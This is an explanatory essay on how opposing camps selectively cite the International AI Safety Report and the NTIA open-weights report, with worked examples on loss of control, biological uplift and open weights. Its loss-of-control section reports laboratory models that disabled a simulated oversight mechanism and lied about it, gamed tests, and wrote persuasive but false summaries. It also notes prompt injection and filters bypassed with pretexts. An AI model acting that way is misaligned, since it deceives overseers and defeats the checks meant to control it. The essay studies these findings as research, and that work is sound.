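# How opposing camps quote consensus reports on AI risk, and when governments set them aside

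## What consensus reports on AI risk are, and the ways they get used

A consensus report is a document in which a panel of experts with differing views summarizes the evidence on a question for policymakers. Climate change, biodiversity and radiation have had such reports for decades. The best-known example for artificial intelligence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which assesses what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause and how far existing techniques can prevent it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner. The report recommends no policies, which is a large part of why campaigners for strict rules, AI companies and people who think the dangers are overblown can all quote it.

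### Origin and editions

The report began at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI, and Britain asked Bengio to deliver it, with about six months for an interim version. Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, brought together the work of 75 experts in time for the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. Bengio admitted that the short schedule had left gaps.

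The first full edition appeared on 29 January 2025, shortly before the AI summit in Paris that February. By then the number of experts had grown to 96 and the text to nearly 300 pages. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks come with it, and which techniques reduce those risks. It lists thirteen risks, including deepfakes, hacking, biological weapons, bias, job losses, copyright and loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it.

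A consensus report can be out of date before it is published. Work on the text of the International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out, OpenAI announced scores for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning, including one that Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note at the front telling readers that AI had become more capable since the writing ended.

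The remedy was the Key Update, a short supplement between full editions. Two followed the first edition, on 15 October and 25 November 2025 (PR Newswire, *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, 2025). The October update described new capabilities and their implications for biological risks, cyber security and the oversight of AI systems (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2025). The November update covered safeguards and how companies and governments manage risk (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *Second Key Update*, 2025).

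The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India later that month (PR Newswire, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts but narrowed the subject to "emerging risks", the ones that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the United Nations' new scientific panel on AI, and its list of risks shrank from thirteen to eight. The edition therefore matters when someone cites "the International AI Safety Report", because the 2025 text has a section on discrimination and the 2026 text does not.

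### Who writes it and who has the last word

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for producing these reports. The Chair, Yoshua Bengio, appoints senior advisers and a writing group, mostly academics and researchers at non-profit institutes. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which also has members from the European Union, the United Nations and, since the 2025 edition, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. A secretariat inside Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) handles the administration with staff at Bengio's institute, Mila.

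Governments therefore choose the advisers but not the writers, and they do not control the text. The Chair has the final say on the scope, the writing group's membership and the wording, and settles any point on which the panel cannot agree. A member who still objects may enter a note of dissent in the published text. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, did so in May 2024. He found the general tone "excessively negative" and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever steps anyone took, which would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also asked for more on human rights and regulation. Nobody else on the panel entered a note.

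When the UK government announced these rules, it credited best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. On the decisive point the two differ. Representatives of 195 states approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, explain, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. AI will not wait that long: five years before the interim report, the leading language models could rarely produce a coherent paragraph. Giving one scientist the last word makes the work fast and keeps ministers away from the text. The cost is political. No government has approved the wording, so a government that disregards it goes back on nothing it signed. Pouget and colleagues make a related point, that scientific rigour does not by itself win political buy-in,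 and they object that Britain set the procedures alone. (British officials later described the procedures as something the Chair and the panel had agreed.)

"Independent" here means that the writers control the text, not that they have no ties to governments or companies. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) rules out any industry or government influence over the content, yet the American on the panel, Saif Khan, worked at the US Department of Commerce, and several other nominees were serving officials. Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, though Japan's nominee came from Sony. Reviewers for the 2025 edition included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and OpenAI joined them for 2026. The writers decide which of the reviewers' comments to adopt.

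A more serious worry is that Bengio, the Chair, has taken a public position on AI risk. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and readers who dislike that position may well question whether he should lead the report. The best reply is the range of views among the contributors. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could escape human control, as well as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a normal technology and that fear of superintelligence leads policymakers astray. This is only a partial reply, because a disclaimer in each edition states that the text need not represent the views of any individual contributor or of the governments behind it.

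The word "consensus" also needs qualifying. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025), who helped write the report, calls it the best available synthesis of evidence and adds that nobody has yet built a mechanism for forming scientific consensus on AI policy. (NeurIPS is the field's largest research conference.) The contributors write that they still disagree on questions "minor and major", but they share a description of the field, including where experts disagree and why.

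Under the rules, reports "will not make policy recommendations". Pouget and colleagues give the usual reason, which is that an assessment should address the issues policymakers face without prescribing actions, so that it keeps its scientific credibility and stays out of global politics. Another, more practical reason is probably that a panel with nominees from the United States, China, the EU and Saudi Arabia would have had great trouble agreeing on what to do.

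This neutrality is incomplete. The interim report's conclusion invokes the precautionary principle to support spending resources on understanding and addressing the risks, which is a mild recommendation. The choice of subject also skews the picture. The report leaves the benefits of AI outside its scope and says plainly that sound policy has to weigh both, but a reader who stops at the list of harms will see only the risks. Seoighe's complaint was similar.

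### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report could not tell governments what to do, so it described why it is hard to decide, a difficulty it called the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities sometimes advance rapidly and unexpectedly, while evidence about the resulting risks builds up slowly. If governments act early on limited evidence, their measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary". If they wait for stronger evidence, society could be unprepared, or mitigation could become impossible, for instance after a sudden leap in capabilities.

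In that passage of the 2025 edition, Bengio et al. write that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances "without having a large body of scientific evidence available". An opponent of new rules can quote this as an admission that the evidence is missing, and argue that a legislature should not burden a whole industry on a guess. A supporter can quote the same words as a warning that the evidence will often not exist when the decision is due, and argue that waiting for it is also a decision. Neither has misread the sentence. They disagree about what a government should do by default when evidence is thin, which the sentence does not address.

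A rough calculation makes the gap visible. Suppose a rule costs *C* and would, if it works, prevent a loss *L*. Let *e* be the chance that it works, and *p* the chance that the harm arrives before firm evidence of it does. Adopting the rule now is better than waiting when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

In the report's sentence, "ineffective" corresponds to a small *e* and "unnecessary" to a small *p*. The warning about waiting corresponds to a *p* that is not small and an *L* that could be enormous. The report gives no value for *p*, and could not honestly have given one, because its experts disagree. Some put risks such as AI-enabled biological attacks or loss of control decades away, while others think AI could cause society-wide harm within a few years. Readers use their own value for *p*, usually one they already had in mind.

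Both imagined speakers also stop too early. The passage goes on to describe early-warning systems and risk management frameworks as ways to soften the dilemma. Some of these trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Presenting the dilemma as a choice between legislating now and doing nothing leaves out these options.

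The 2026 summary restates the dilemma in milder terms. Acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. The summary no longer includes the suggestions that early measures might prove unnecessary and that delay might make mitigation impossible, which had been the two sides' most quotable phrases.

### What governments do with expert knowledge

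Scholars had studied the gap between expert advice and policy for decades before anyone wrote a report on AI. Carol Weiss published the standard account in 1979, after years of studying how the US government used social research. AcaWiki's summary of her article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, lists seven models of how research is used. Four distinctions from this literature matter for the AI reports.

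Most scientists hope for direct use, in which officials consult the research when they have a decision to make and it helps them choose. Weiss thought this rare, and called the belief that commissioned studies regularly work this way "wildly optimistic". In her account, it requires a well-defined decision, officials with authority over it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings must be clear-cut and well supported, reach the officials while they are considering the issue, and not run against strong political interests. The International AI Safety Report does well on timing, since Bengio's team has published each full text just before a summit. It does badly on nearly all the other conditions, because it addresses no particular decision, many of its findings record disagreement by design, and large sums of money depend on how governments interpret them.

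Research can also change how people understand a problem without settling any particular decision. Weiss called this enlightenment and thought it the main way social research influences policy. Conaway quotes an earlier article in which Weiss wrote that officials use research "less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". The phrase "evidence dilemma" may have this kind of influence, because a legislator can start to argue in its terms without citing the source. Weiss also worried that wrong generalisations spread in the same way as good ones, and that sensational findings crowd out important ones.

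A third use comes after a decision, when an agency under attack can cite research to deflect criticism or ally itself with well-known researchers to raise its prestige. Weiss called such uses tactical. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) keeps the term, alongside "instrumental" for direct use and "conceptual" for enlightenment.

Finally, people use research as ammunition. Weiss observed that once a dispute has hardened, new evidence is unlikely to change the participants' positions, and research becomes "grist to the mill". She found this use acceptable because findings are more likely to affect the outcome when partisans fight for them. Her main condition was that all sides should have access to the research.

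The political scientist Christina Boswell developed the two political uses further in *The Political Uses of Expert Knowledge* (2009), a study of immigration policy in Britain, Germany and the European Commission. Knowledge has a legitimising function when simply having it makes an organisation look competent and strengthens its claim to resources or to control over an issue. It has a substantiating function when it lends authority to a particular position in a contested debate. A ministry that wants to substantiate a position therefore needs findings that support it, while one that wants legitimacy needs only to have commissioned respectable experts, almost regardless of what they find.

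The ministerial forewords to the AI reports already show some of this. The French and British ministers who introduced the 2025 edition called AI "the defining opportunity of our generation", though the report itself leaves the opportunities aside. In the 2026 edition, India's minister stressed fair access to computing power and data, which has no section of its own there.

In *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004), the science policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz argued that more research can feed a dispute it was meant to settle, because nature is complicated enough for science to supply each side with its own legitimate facts. Different disciplines also tend to go with different values. In the dispute over genetically modified crops, an ecologist and a plant geneticist look at different things and worry about different things, and both do sound work. On this view, much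 of what people call uncertainty is a mismatch between competing bodies of knowledge, which further study may increase. Sarewitz concluded that the participants have to bring their conflict of values into the open and deal with it politically before science can help much.

A list of thirteen risks, with the disagreements noted under each, seems to offer plenty of material for such a dispute. But Sarewitz's argument gives only limited grounds for pessimism. Pouget and colleagues answer, in effect, that shared scientific understanding was necessary for progress on climate change and radiation, even if it guaranteed nothing. Some disagreements about AI are also about facts. The 2025 edition treats scams, biased outputs and AI-generated sexual images of children as harms that are already well established, so anyone who calls them speculative has to argue against the whole panel. Sarewitz's argument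 applies most strongly to the evidence dilemma, where the parties may accept every stated fact and still disagree about how much caution those facts call for.

### Selective, strategic and legitimating use

These academic categories are loose. Landry's *The Ladder of Research Utilization* reports the complaint that "conceptual" use and "symbolic" use (using knowledge to legitimate one's own views) have become catchalls. Three narrower terms work better for judging particular quotations.

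*Strategic citation* is citing a report to win an argument or gain authority, whether or not the quotation is fair. *Selective citation* is quoting the part of a report that supports a position and leaving out qualifications or findings that do not support it. *Legitimating use* is citing a report to justify a decision already made on other grounds. This is narrower than Boswell's legitimising function, which concerns an organisation's standing and need not involve a particular decision.

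The three can occur separately. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique from the field of system safety, is a clear case of strategic citation without distortion. It quotes the 2025 edition's finding that existing tests often miss hazards and over- or underestimate AI capabilities and risks because test conditions differ from the real world. It then uses this finding to criticize the report's own focus on technical methods. The quotation is accurate and includes both directions of error. Bengio's team would presumably stand by the finding, though they might reject the conclusion the critique draws from it.

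The November 2025 update offers material for the other kind. In it, Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, an attack that uses specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, had been succeeding less often over time, but that sophisticated attackers still got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. A company that quoted only the decline, or a campaigner who quoted only the success rate, would be quoting accurately but would mislead the audience about how well the defences work.

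A quotation is misleading if the material it leaves out would change what a reasonable listener concludes on the point at issue, even if the quoted words are true. Omission alone is not a fault, since every quotation omits something and nobody can read 300 pages into the record at a hearing. A speaker who cites the finding on prompt injection to show that attacks are a real problem can fairly leave out the trend. If the same speaker claims that safeguards are making no progress, the audience needs to know the trend.

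### Three camps and three questions

The people who quote these reports fall roughly into three camps, each divided internally. Safety advocates want binding rules or a slowdown because of severe AI risks. Some would halt work on the most powerful systems, while others would settle for mandatory testing and disclosure. The industry camp includes AI developers, their investors and their trade associations. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have different interests from companies that sell access to closed ones, and large companies can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups. Risk skeptics doubt that catastrophic risks are real, or that the evidence for them is strong enough to justify special rules. Narayanan and Kapoor are in this camp, and they take present harms from AI seriously. Other skeptics object to regulation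 on principle, or fear that it would let China take the lead in AI. The camps also overlap, since a developer may support a safety law that its trade association opposes.

Because of these divisions, a speaker's camp is a rather poor guide to whether a particular citation is fair. Three questions are more useful.

A citation is probably a legitimating use if the speaker had settled on the policy before the report appeared, as when a government announces a policy in December and cites a January report for it in February. But a decision made before publication may still have been influenced by the contents, because the interim report was public from May 2024 and panel members see a near-final draft of each edition. Citations can also miss a report's influence, since an official whose thinking it changed may never cite it.

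Speakers often invoke a consensus report without quoting any passage from it. They mention the hundred experts and the thirty countries, then attach a conclusion the experts never drew, relying on the panel's authority rather than its findings. When a speaker does quote the report, the edition and exact wording matter, as the two versions of the evidence dilemma show.

When a speaker quotes a finding without its qualification, the qualification is usually in the report's next sentence. When a government doesn't quote the report at all, it matters how much its officials knew about it. Officials in countries that nominated panel members can hardly plead ignorance, because the UK government's notice on the *International AI Safety Report* panel makes it part of each member's role to "share and promote the findings" at home.

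## Three disputed findings and what each camp quotes from them

Safety advocates, companies and risk skeptics can all support their case by quoting selectively from the findings on loss of control, AI help with biological weapons, and open-weight models. Bengio's team rewrote all three findings between January 2025 and February 2026, sometimes changing only a few words, so it matters which edition a speaker quotes as well as which half of the sentence.

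### Loss of control

In the 2025 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a set of "hypothetical future scenarios". According to them, experts broadly agree that current systems lack the capabilities to pose this risk, but disagree widely about the next several years. Some consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some think it has a modest likelihood but deserves attention because of its severity.

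The chapter behind that summary explains the disagreement. Most of the debate concerns active loss of control, in which a system hides what it is doing or resists shutdown. This requires the system to have capabilities that could undermine human control and to use them. Researchers have proposed a list of such capabilities, including deception, autonomous planning, hacking and knowledge of its own situation, but nobody knows which combination would be enough. Nobody can rule out that AI will acquire these capabilities within several years if progress is extremely rapid, but this is unlikely if progress is any slower. According to the chapter, the evidence was compatible with slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress.

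Much of the worry that a system would use such capabilities comes from how developers train AI. They reward behaviour that human judges approve of, and the judges make mistakes. In one experiment, people rated AI-written summaries under time pressure, and the system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less true, some with invented quotations. There is also a theoretical argument that most goals are easier to reach if nobody can interfere, so a very capable system with the wrong goal would have an incentive to evade its overseers. The report warns of significant limits on what can be inferred from the mathematical models behind this argument. It also calls the evidence mixed on whether such training problems will get easier or harder to fix as systems improve.

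In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add a third condition: people must deploy the system somewhere that gives it access and opportunity to do harm. The three conditions form a chain, which can be written roughly as

*P*(loss of control) = *c* × *u* × *d*

where *c* is the chance that a system acquires the capabilities, *u* the chance that it would use them if it had them, and *d* the chance that people then deploy it somewhere it can. Someone who puts each at 0.8 gets about a one in two chance of loss of control. Someone who puts each at 0.2 gets less than one in a hundred. Neither person needs to hold an extreme view about any single step for their conclusions to be sixty-fold apart. (The numbers are only illustrations, and the report contains no such estimate.) This fits the 2026 explanation that experts disagree about loss of control because they disagree about future capabilities,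 behaviour and deployment.

Two other changes affect quotation more directly, and the first is in how the report describes expert opinion. In the 2026 key points, some experts still consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to merit attention because of their potential severity. The key points no longer mention a separate group who consider loss of control likely. An advocate who wants to say that some of the panel's experts expect loss of control now has to quote the older edition, and ought to mention that the newer one words it differently.

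The second change concerns current systems. The 2025 report stated that existing AI was not capable of undermining human control. The 2026 report described "early signs of relevant capabilities", though not at levels that would enable loss of control. The new evidence came largely from laboratory experiments. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it when confronted. Models had also become better at telling a test from real use and at finding loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities might go undetected before release. This somewhat weakens the conclusion that current systems are not capable enough to cause loss of control, since it rests partly on tests.

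A risk skeptic could accurately quote "hypothetical" and the consensus about current systems to answer a claim that today's chatbots are about to escape. Those quotations don't answer a claim about the next several years, because the next sentence in the 2025 summary says that experts are divided on that. A safety advocate could quote "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", but in both editions that phrase follows a statement that *some* experts give credence to outcomes that severe. Quoting it without that statement makes a view held by an unspecified share of the experts look like a finding of the whole panel.

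Companies can use the finding too. In his statement on the Paris summit of February 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, wrote that nearly 100 experts had published a report highlighting AI's potential to contribute to catastrophic misuse or loss of control. He did not mention that the experts agreed existing systems could not cause loss of control, or that some of them found the idea implausible. The omission seems fairly mild, since Amodei was arguing that governments should prepare for future systems, and nothing he left out contradicts that. But readers would probably think the experts were more united than they were.

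### Help with biological weapons

The 2025 edition reports that when OpenAI tested its o1 model on planning the creation of known biological threats, evaluators rated the model's plans above those of experts with a PhD 72% of the time. Some of the plans contained details that the evaluators could not find online. OpenAI concluded that o1 could meaningfully help experts with operational planning, and raised its assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium". Models from 2023 had offered no significant improvement over plans that people made using only the internet.

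The 72% comes with several qualifications. OpenAI did not test whether o1 was useful to novices, the group most discussions worry about. Even with a good plan, making a biological weapon still requires expertise, materials and skilled physical work. The model's laboratory instructions often left out crucial safety information. Nobody had published an evaluation of how well novices do laboratory work under an AI's guidance, and Bengio and colleagues said that this made the credibility of the risk "an area of substantial debate". Much of the other relevant evidence is secret.

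By 2026 the headline was about what several companies had done, rather than one company's rating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each released models with extra safeguards during 2025. OpenAI called this a "precautionary approach", adopted without "definitive evidence" that its model had reached the threshold. Anthropic also found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning alert under the company's safety framework.

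These statements are easy to misquote because three claims sound alike:

- Tests show that the model can give novices meaningful help with a weapon.
- Tests cannot exclude that it can.
- Tests have not shown that it can.

The companies made the second and third claims, which are compatible. An advocate who turns the second into the first overstates the finding. A skeptic who quotes only the third implies that the companies found nothing to worry about, but they were concerned enough to add new safeguards. When both claims are true, the right response depends on how much caution someone wants under uncertainty, which is the evidence dilemma applied to a single product.

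The 2026 edition also reports stronger AI capabilities and better measurements of them. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Anthropic reported an *uplift study*, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only a baseline such as the internet. In that study, models without safeguards substantially helped with tasks standing in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier uplift studies had found small effects or none, generally without statistical significance. Bengio and colleagues still call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed and say that larger studies are needed to confirm the new results.

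Researchers measure how much AI helps with stand-in tasks, which are similar but harmless procedures, partly for legal reasons. A realistic experiment might breach national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, and publishing its results could help an attacker. Nobody knows whether the resulting evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk. Both camps tend to need this qualification, but neither has much reason to mention it.

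An advocate could quote the 94%, which is a real result but covers only answering questions on laboratory problems, one step of many. A skeptic could quote the earlier null results, which are also real, and leave out that the report describes them as small, potentially unrepresentative and quickly outdated. A company could point to its new filters and leave out that researchers got around such filters by claiming to do legitimate research or by using alternative terms, and that many safeguards have not been thoroughly tested.

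Statistics on specialised biological tools can mislead in a different way. One study in the 2026 edition found that 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The share of top tools that were both is therefore 0.23 × 0.615, or about 14%. Quoting 61.5% as the share of biological AI tools that are both dangerous and freely available overstates it more than fourfold.

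The evidence also comes largely from the companies, so an industry speaker who cites the consensus report on biological risk may be lending the panel's authority to the industry's own tests. That isn't a reason to discount the tests, since a company has little obvious interest in finding that its product might help a terrorist, although it may like to appear both powerful and responsible. But it does make it important to know what the panel added, which on this finding was mostly the caveats.

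### Open weights and marginal risk

Both editions describe the same basic trade-off. Releasing a model's weights lets researchers inspect it, lets small firms and speakers of minority languages adapt it, and lets users keep their data on their own computers. Releasing the weights also makes safeguards easier to remove and monitoring harder, and nobody can recall the copies. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that a leading open model of the time, Llama 3.1 405B, fits on a USB stick.

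The argument is mostly about how to measure the danger of open models. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technology. If a would-be attacker can already find the same information with a search engine, releasing a model that provides it adds little risk. Measuring marginal risk avoids blaming open models for dangers that would exist without them.

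Evidence on marginal risk doesn't always favour open release. The 2025 report cites early studies in which 2023 chatbots did not significantly increase biological risk beyond what the internet already posed. It also cites several studies showing that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion significantly increased the creation of sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. A supporter of open release who quotes only the first result as the verdict on marginal risk leaves out the second, which is in the following sentence.

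There is also a problem with adding up. Let *R*₀ be the risk before any release and *R*ₙ the risk after the *n*th. The marginal risk of each release is

*m*ₙ = *R*ₙ − *R*ₙ₋₁.

Suppose a society would tolerate a rise of at most one percentage point in the yearly chance of some disaster, and each new model adds a tenth of a point. A reviewer who compares each model only with the one before will find a trivial increase every time, even when the eleventh release takes the total past the limit. The 2025 edition calls this the "boiling frog" scenario and concludes that companies or regulators must first settle on a tolerable level of total risk. However, better defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

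The 2026 edition gives marginal risk less weight than the 2025 edition did. The 2025 edition reported a "high-level consensus" that people should evaluate the risks of openness in terms of marginal risk. The 2026 edition calls marginal risk "one approach" and describes it as complex in practice. It also moves the warning about small increases adding up into the key points at the top of the section. An industry speaker who still cites the 2025 consensus is citing a claim the report no longer makes in that form.

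Critics of open release can also quote the 2026 edition, which states that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers of open-weight models "should not release models without evaluating ...", using additional tests as well as the ones for closed models. The report makes no policy recommendations, but this comes close to one. The surrounding sentences list the difficulties, including that capabilities develop unpredictably and that evaluators would have to anticipate a danger before an irreversible release. The sentence is about what developers should do and does not call for a law, so a campaigner who cited it in support of mandatory licensing would be going further than it does.

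Some of the new evidence supports the other camp. Filtering harmful material out of the training data was ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences added afterwards, although the model may also lose some useful abilities. OpenAI tried to retrain its open-weight models for harm before releasing them in August 2025, and reported that the retrained models did not reach its high-capability threshold. But other research found that bad actors can disable safeguards by retraining models on harmful examples, and Bengio and colleagues list how well these defences work in the real world as a key gap in the evidence.

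### The NTIA report and its readers

The best-documented case of competing readings concerns a US government report that made recommendations. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department to advise him on powerful AI models with widely available weights. The task went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications. It received 332 public comments and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* at the end of July 2024.

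NTIA used a stricter definition of marginal risk than the International AI Safety Report did. A risk counted only if it was greater for open models than for closed ones, greater than for other technologies and smaller AI models, and greater for future open models than for those already released. In effect, the agency subtracted the highest of three baselines:

*m* = *R*(new open model) − max[*R*(closed models), *R*(other technology), *R*(existing open models)].

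Adding a baseline can lower *m* but never raise it, so this definition makes restrictions harder to justify. The agency warned that the approach did not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model merely because equally unsafe systems already existed. The third condition also has a practical rationale, since a ban on future releases cannot affect weights that people have already downloaded.

NTIA's central conclusion was that current evidence was not sufficient to determine definitively either that restrictions on model weights were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. The agency therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the results, with restrictions on access to models among the possible actions. *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* summarizes this advice as no restriction "at this time", with active monitoring and the option to restrict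 certain classes of weights later.

The agency's own publicity stressed different parts of its advice. NTIA (2024) titled its press release "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", and the text says that the government should refrain from *immediately* restricting the largest systems. The fact sheet NTIA (2024) published the same day is titled "Calls for Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions" and limits the advice to *currently available* systems. Both documents mention monitoring, but someone who read only the press release's headline would learn that the agency supported open models and not that it wanted to monitor them.

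Supporters of open release used the first reading. The Open Technology Institute, a programme at the think tank New America that campaigns for fair access to technology, responded on the day of publication with *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024). The title turns a conditional recommendation into an endorsement, but the text is fairer and credits the agency with setting out both benefits and risks. In the trade press, Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) presents the agency as an advocate in its headline, while the article quotes it on how hard it is to predict what future models will do. FedScoop led instead with the recommendation that the government monitor the risks and be prepared to act if they intensified.

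None of these is a misquotation, but the favourable headlines left out the time limit, which is most of the content of a recommendation about a fast-moving technology. A legislator told that "the government should not restrict open weights" would at least set a different budget from one told that "the government should not restrict open weights yet, and should prepare to."

Critics of open release had more to quote in the agency's reasoning than in its recommendation. The agency accepted that users can strip safeguards from open models more easily than from closed ones and that releases cannot feasibly be reversed. It also conceded that its plan had a serious weakness because, unless research and monitoring improve, evidence that would justify restricting weights might arise only after developers had released models with the dangerous capabilities. A critic could quote that as proof that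 waiting is a mistake, but would need to add that the agency knew of the problem and proposed *leading indicators* as the remedy, such as the capabilities of the best closed models, which it expected open models to match within months or years.

The indicator idea makes the report useful for anticipating what open models will be able to do, which its readers mostly missed, but it also means that the report's findings can go out of date. In July 2024 the agency wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. That sentence can still be quoted, but it no longer describes the evidence. Within about a year, closed models had appeared whose developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By the agency's own logic, the next question was how soon open models would follow. The 2026 edition put the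 general gap between the best closed and open models at less than a year, which would suggest some time in 2026 if the gap in biology is similar. It may not be, particularly if developers filter their training data.

The gap had narrowed during 2025. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed about as well on several benchmarks as o1, the model that had led OpenAI to raise its biological risk rating. R1 arrived about four months after o1, and NTIA had advised the government to track this kind of lag. Bengio and colleagues also point to the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, and to the open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025, its first since 2019.

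### Why people read the same text differently

One explanation is that people form views of risk, and of who counts as an expert, that suit their values. *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman, 2010; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2011) proposes this to explain why people disagree about facts on which scientists largely agree. The study covered climate change, nuclear waste disposal and laws that let people carry concealed handguns, but not AI.

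The researchers surveyed about 1,500 American adults and sorted them by their values, such as whether they leaned towards individualism or towards equality and community. They then described fictional scientists with excellent credentials. Each participant read an excerpt from a scientist's book, randomly assigned to present the risk as high or low, and said whether they considered the scientist a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. Since the credentials were the same in both versions, any difference in their answers had to come from the scientist's position.

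When the scientist described climate change as an established risk, participants with individualistic values were more than 70 percentage points less likely than those with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians were more than 50 points less likely than the individualists to accept him. Kahan and colleagues inferred that if people mainly recognise scientists they agree with as experts, the two groups will form different impressions of what most scientists think, and each will sincerely believe the consensus is on its side.

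If the same holds for AI, a reader who expects catastrophe would see Yoshua Bengio as an authority, while a reader who dislikes regulation would see him as a campaigner who signed a letter calling for a pause. That seems plausible, but the experiment supports it only indirectly. Participants judged individual fictional scientists, whereas the International AI Safety Report has a large panel that includes dissenters. They were also members of the public, and most people who quote AI reports in policy disputes do so professionally, for an employer or a cause. Opinions on AI may also not divide along the same values as opinions on guns and climate.

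A bigger difficulty is that the mechanism explains why people reject experts better than why they quote them selectively. Kahan's participants refused to accept a scientist as an expert when the scientist's views clashed with their own. In the NTIA case, everyone accepted the agency's authority and tried to claim it for their own side. We don't need a psychological theory to explain that, because the agency's conclusion had two parts and each side needed only one of them. The experiment is probably more useful for understanding governments and commentators who dismiss a panel altogether, because it suggests that adding more distinguished members would not persuade them.

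Other researchers dispute how far the theory goes. According to van der Linden (2017, *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*), it predicts that telling the public about a scientific consensus will push opposing groups further apart, and this prediction has largely failed. The two positions are partly about different things, since Kahan's experiment measured whom people accept as an expert. A person may discount an individual scientist and still move a little on hearing that nearly all scientists agree. If van der Linden is right, a plain statement of agreement is worth publicising, but there is little such agreement on loss of control, biological weapons and open weights. The clearest example of agreement was the 2025 consensus that current systems could not cause loss of control, which mainly helps the skeptics.

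### What the authors changed

The 2026 edition narrows its scope to emerging risks because the evidence dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is thinnest, so it concentrates on the most uncertain questions by design. The 2025 edition covered speculative risks alongside well-established harms such as privacy violations. Some risks in the 2026 edition, such as scams and AI-assisted cyberattacks, also have documented cases, but a larger share of the text now describes what nobody knows. This gives skeptics more uncertainty to quote and advocates more support for saying that the world's experts are concentrating on severe risks.

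The executive summary shrank from ten pages to three, and the team also issued a separate summary for policymakers. A busy official is more likely to read three pages, and most of the caveats are still there, often in the same short paragraph as the finding. The entry on biological weapons, for example, covers what models can provide, the companies' safeguards, and the difficulty of knowing how much material barriers still hinder attackers. But the three-page version omits the mixed results of the uplift studies, so a reader has to go to the full chapter to learn how much depends on a few experiments.

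Each section on a risk now ends with fixed headings covering what has changed since the last edition, the gaps in the evidence, the available mitigations and the challenges for policymakers. These headings help readers find a qualification that a speaker has left out, but they may also make such omissions easier, because the qualification is now pages away from the finding, where in 2025 it was often in the next sentence.

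The Key Updates of October and November 2025 kept the series more current, but they also brought it to five texts in under two years, counting the 2024 interim report. Speakers can therefore choose the text that suits them, citing the 2025 report to say that experts consider loss of control likely or agree on marginal risk, or the 2026 report for early signs of dangerous capabilities. Readers can detect most of this selection if the citation gives a year, but not if it says only "the International AI Safety Report."

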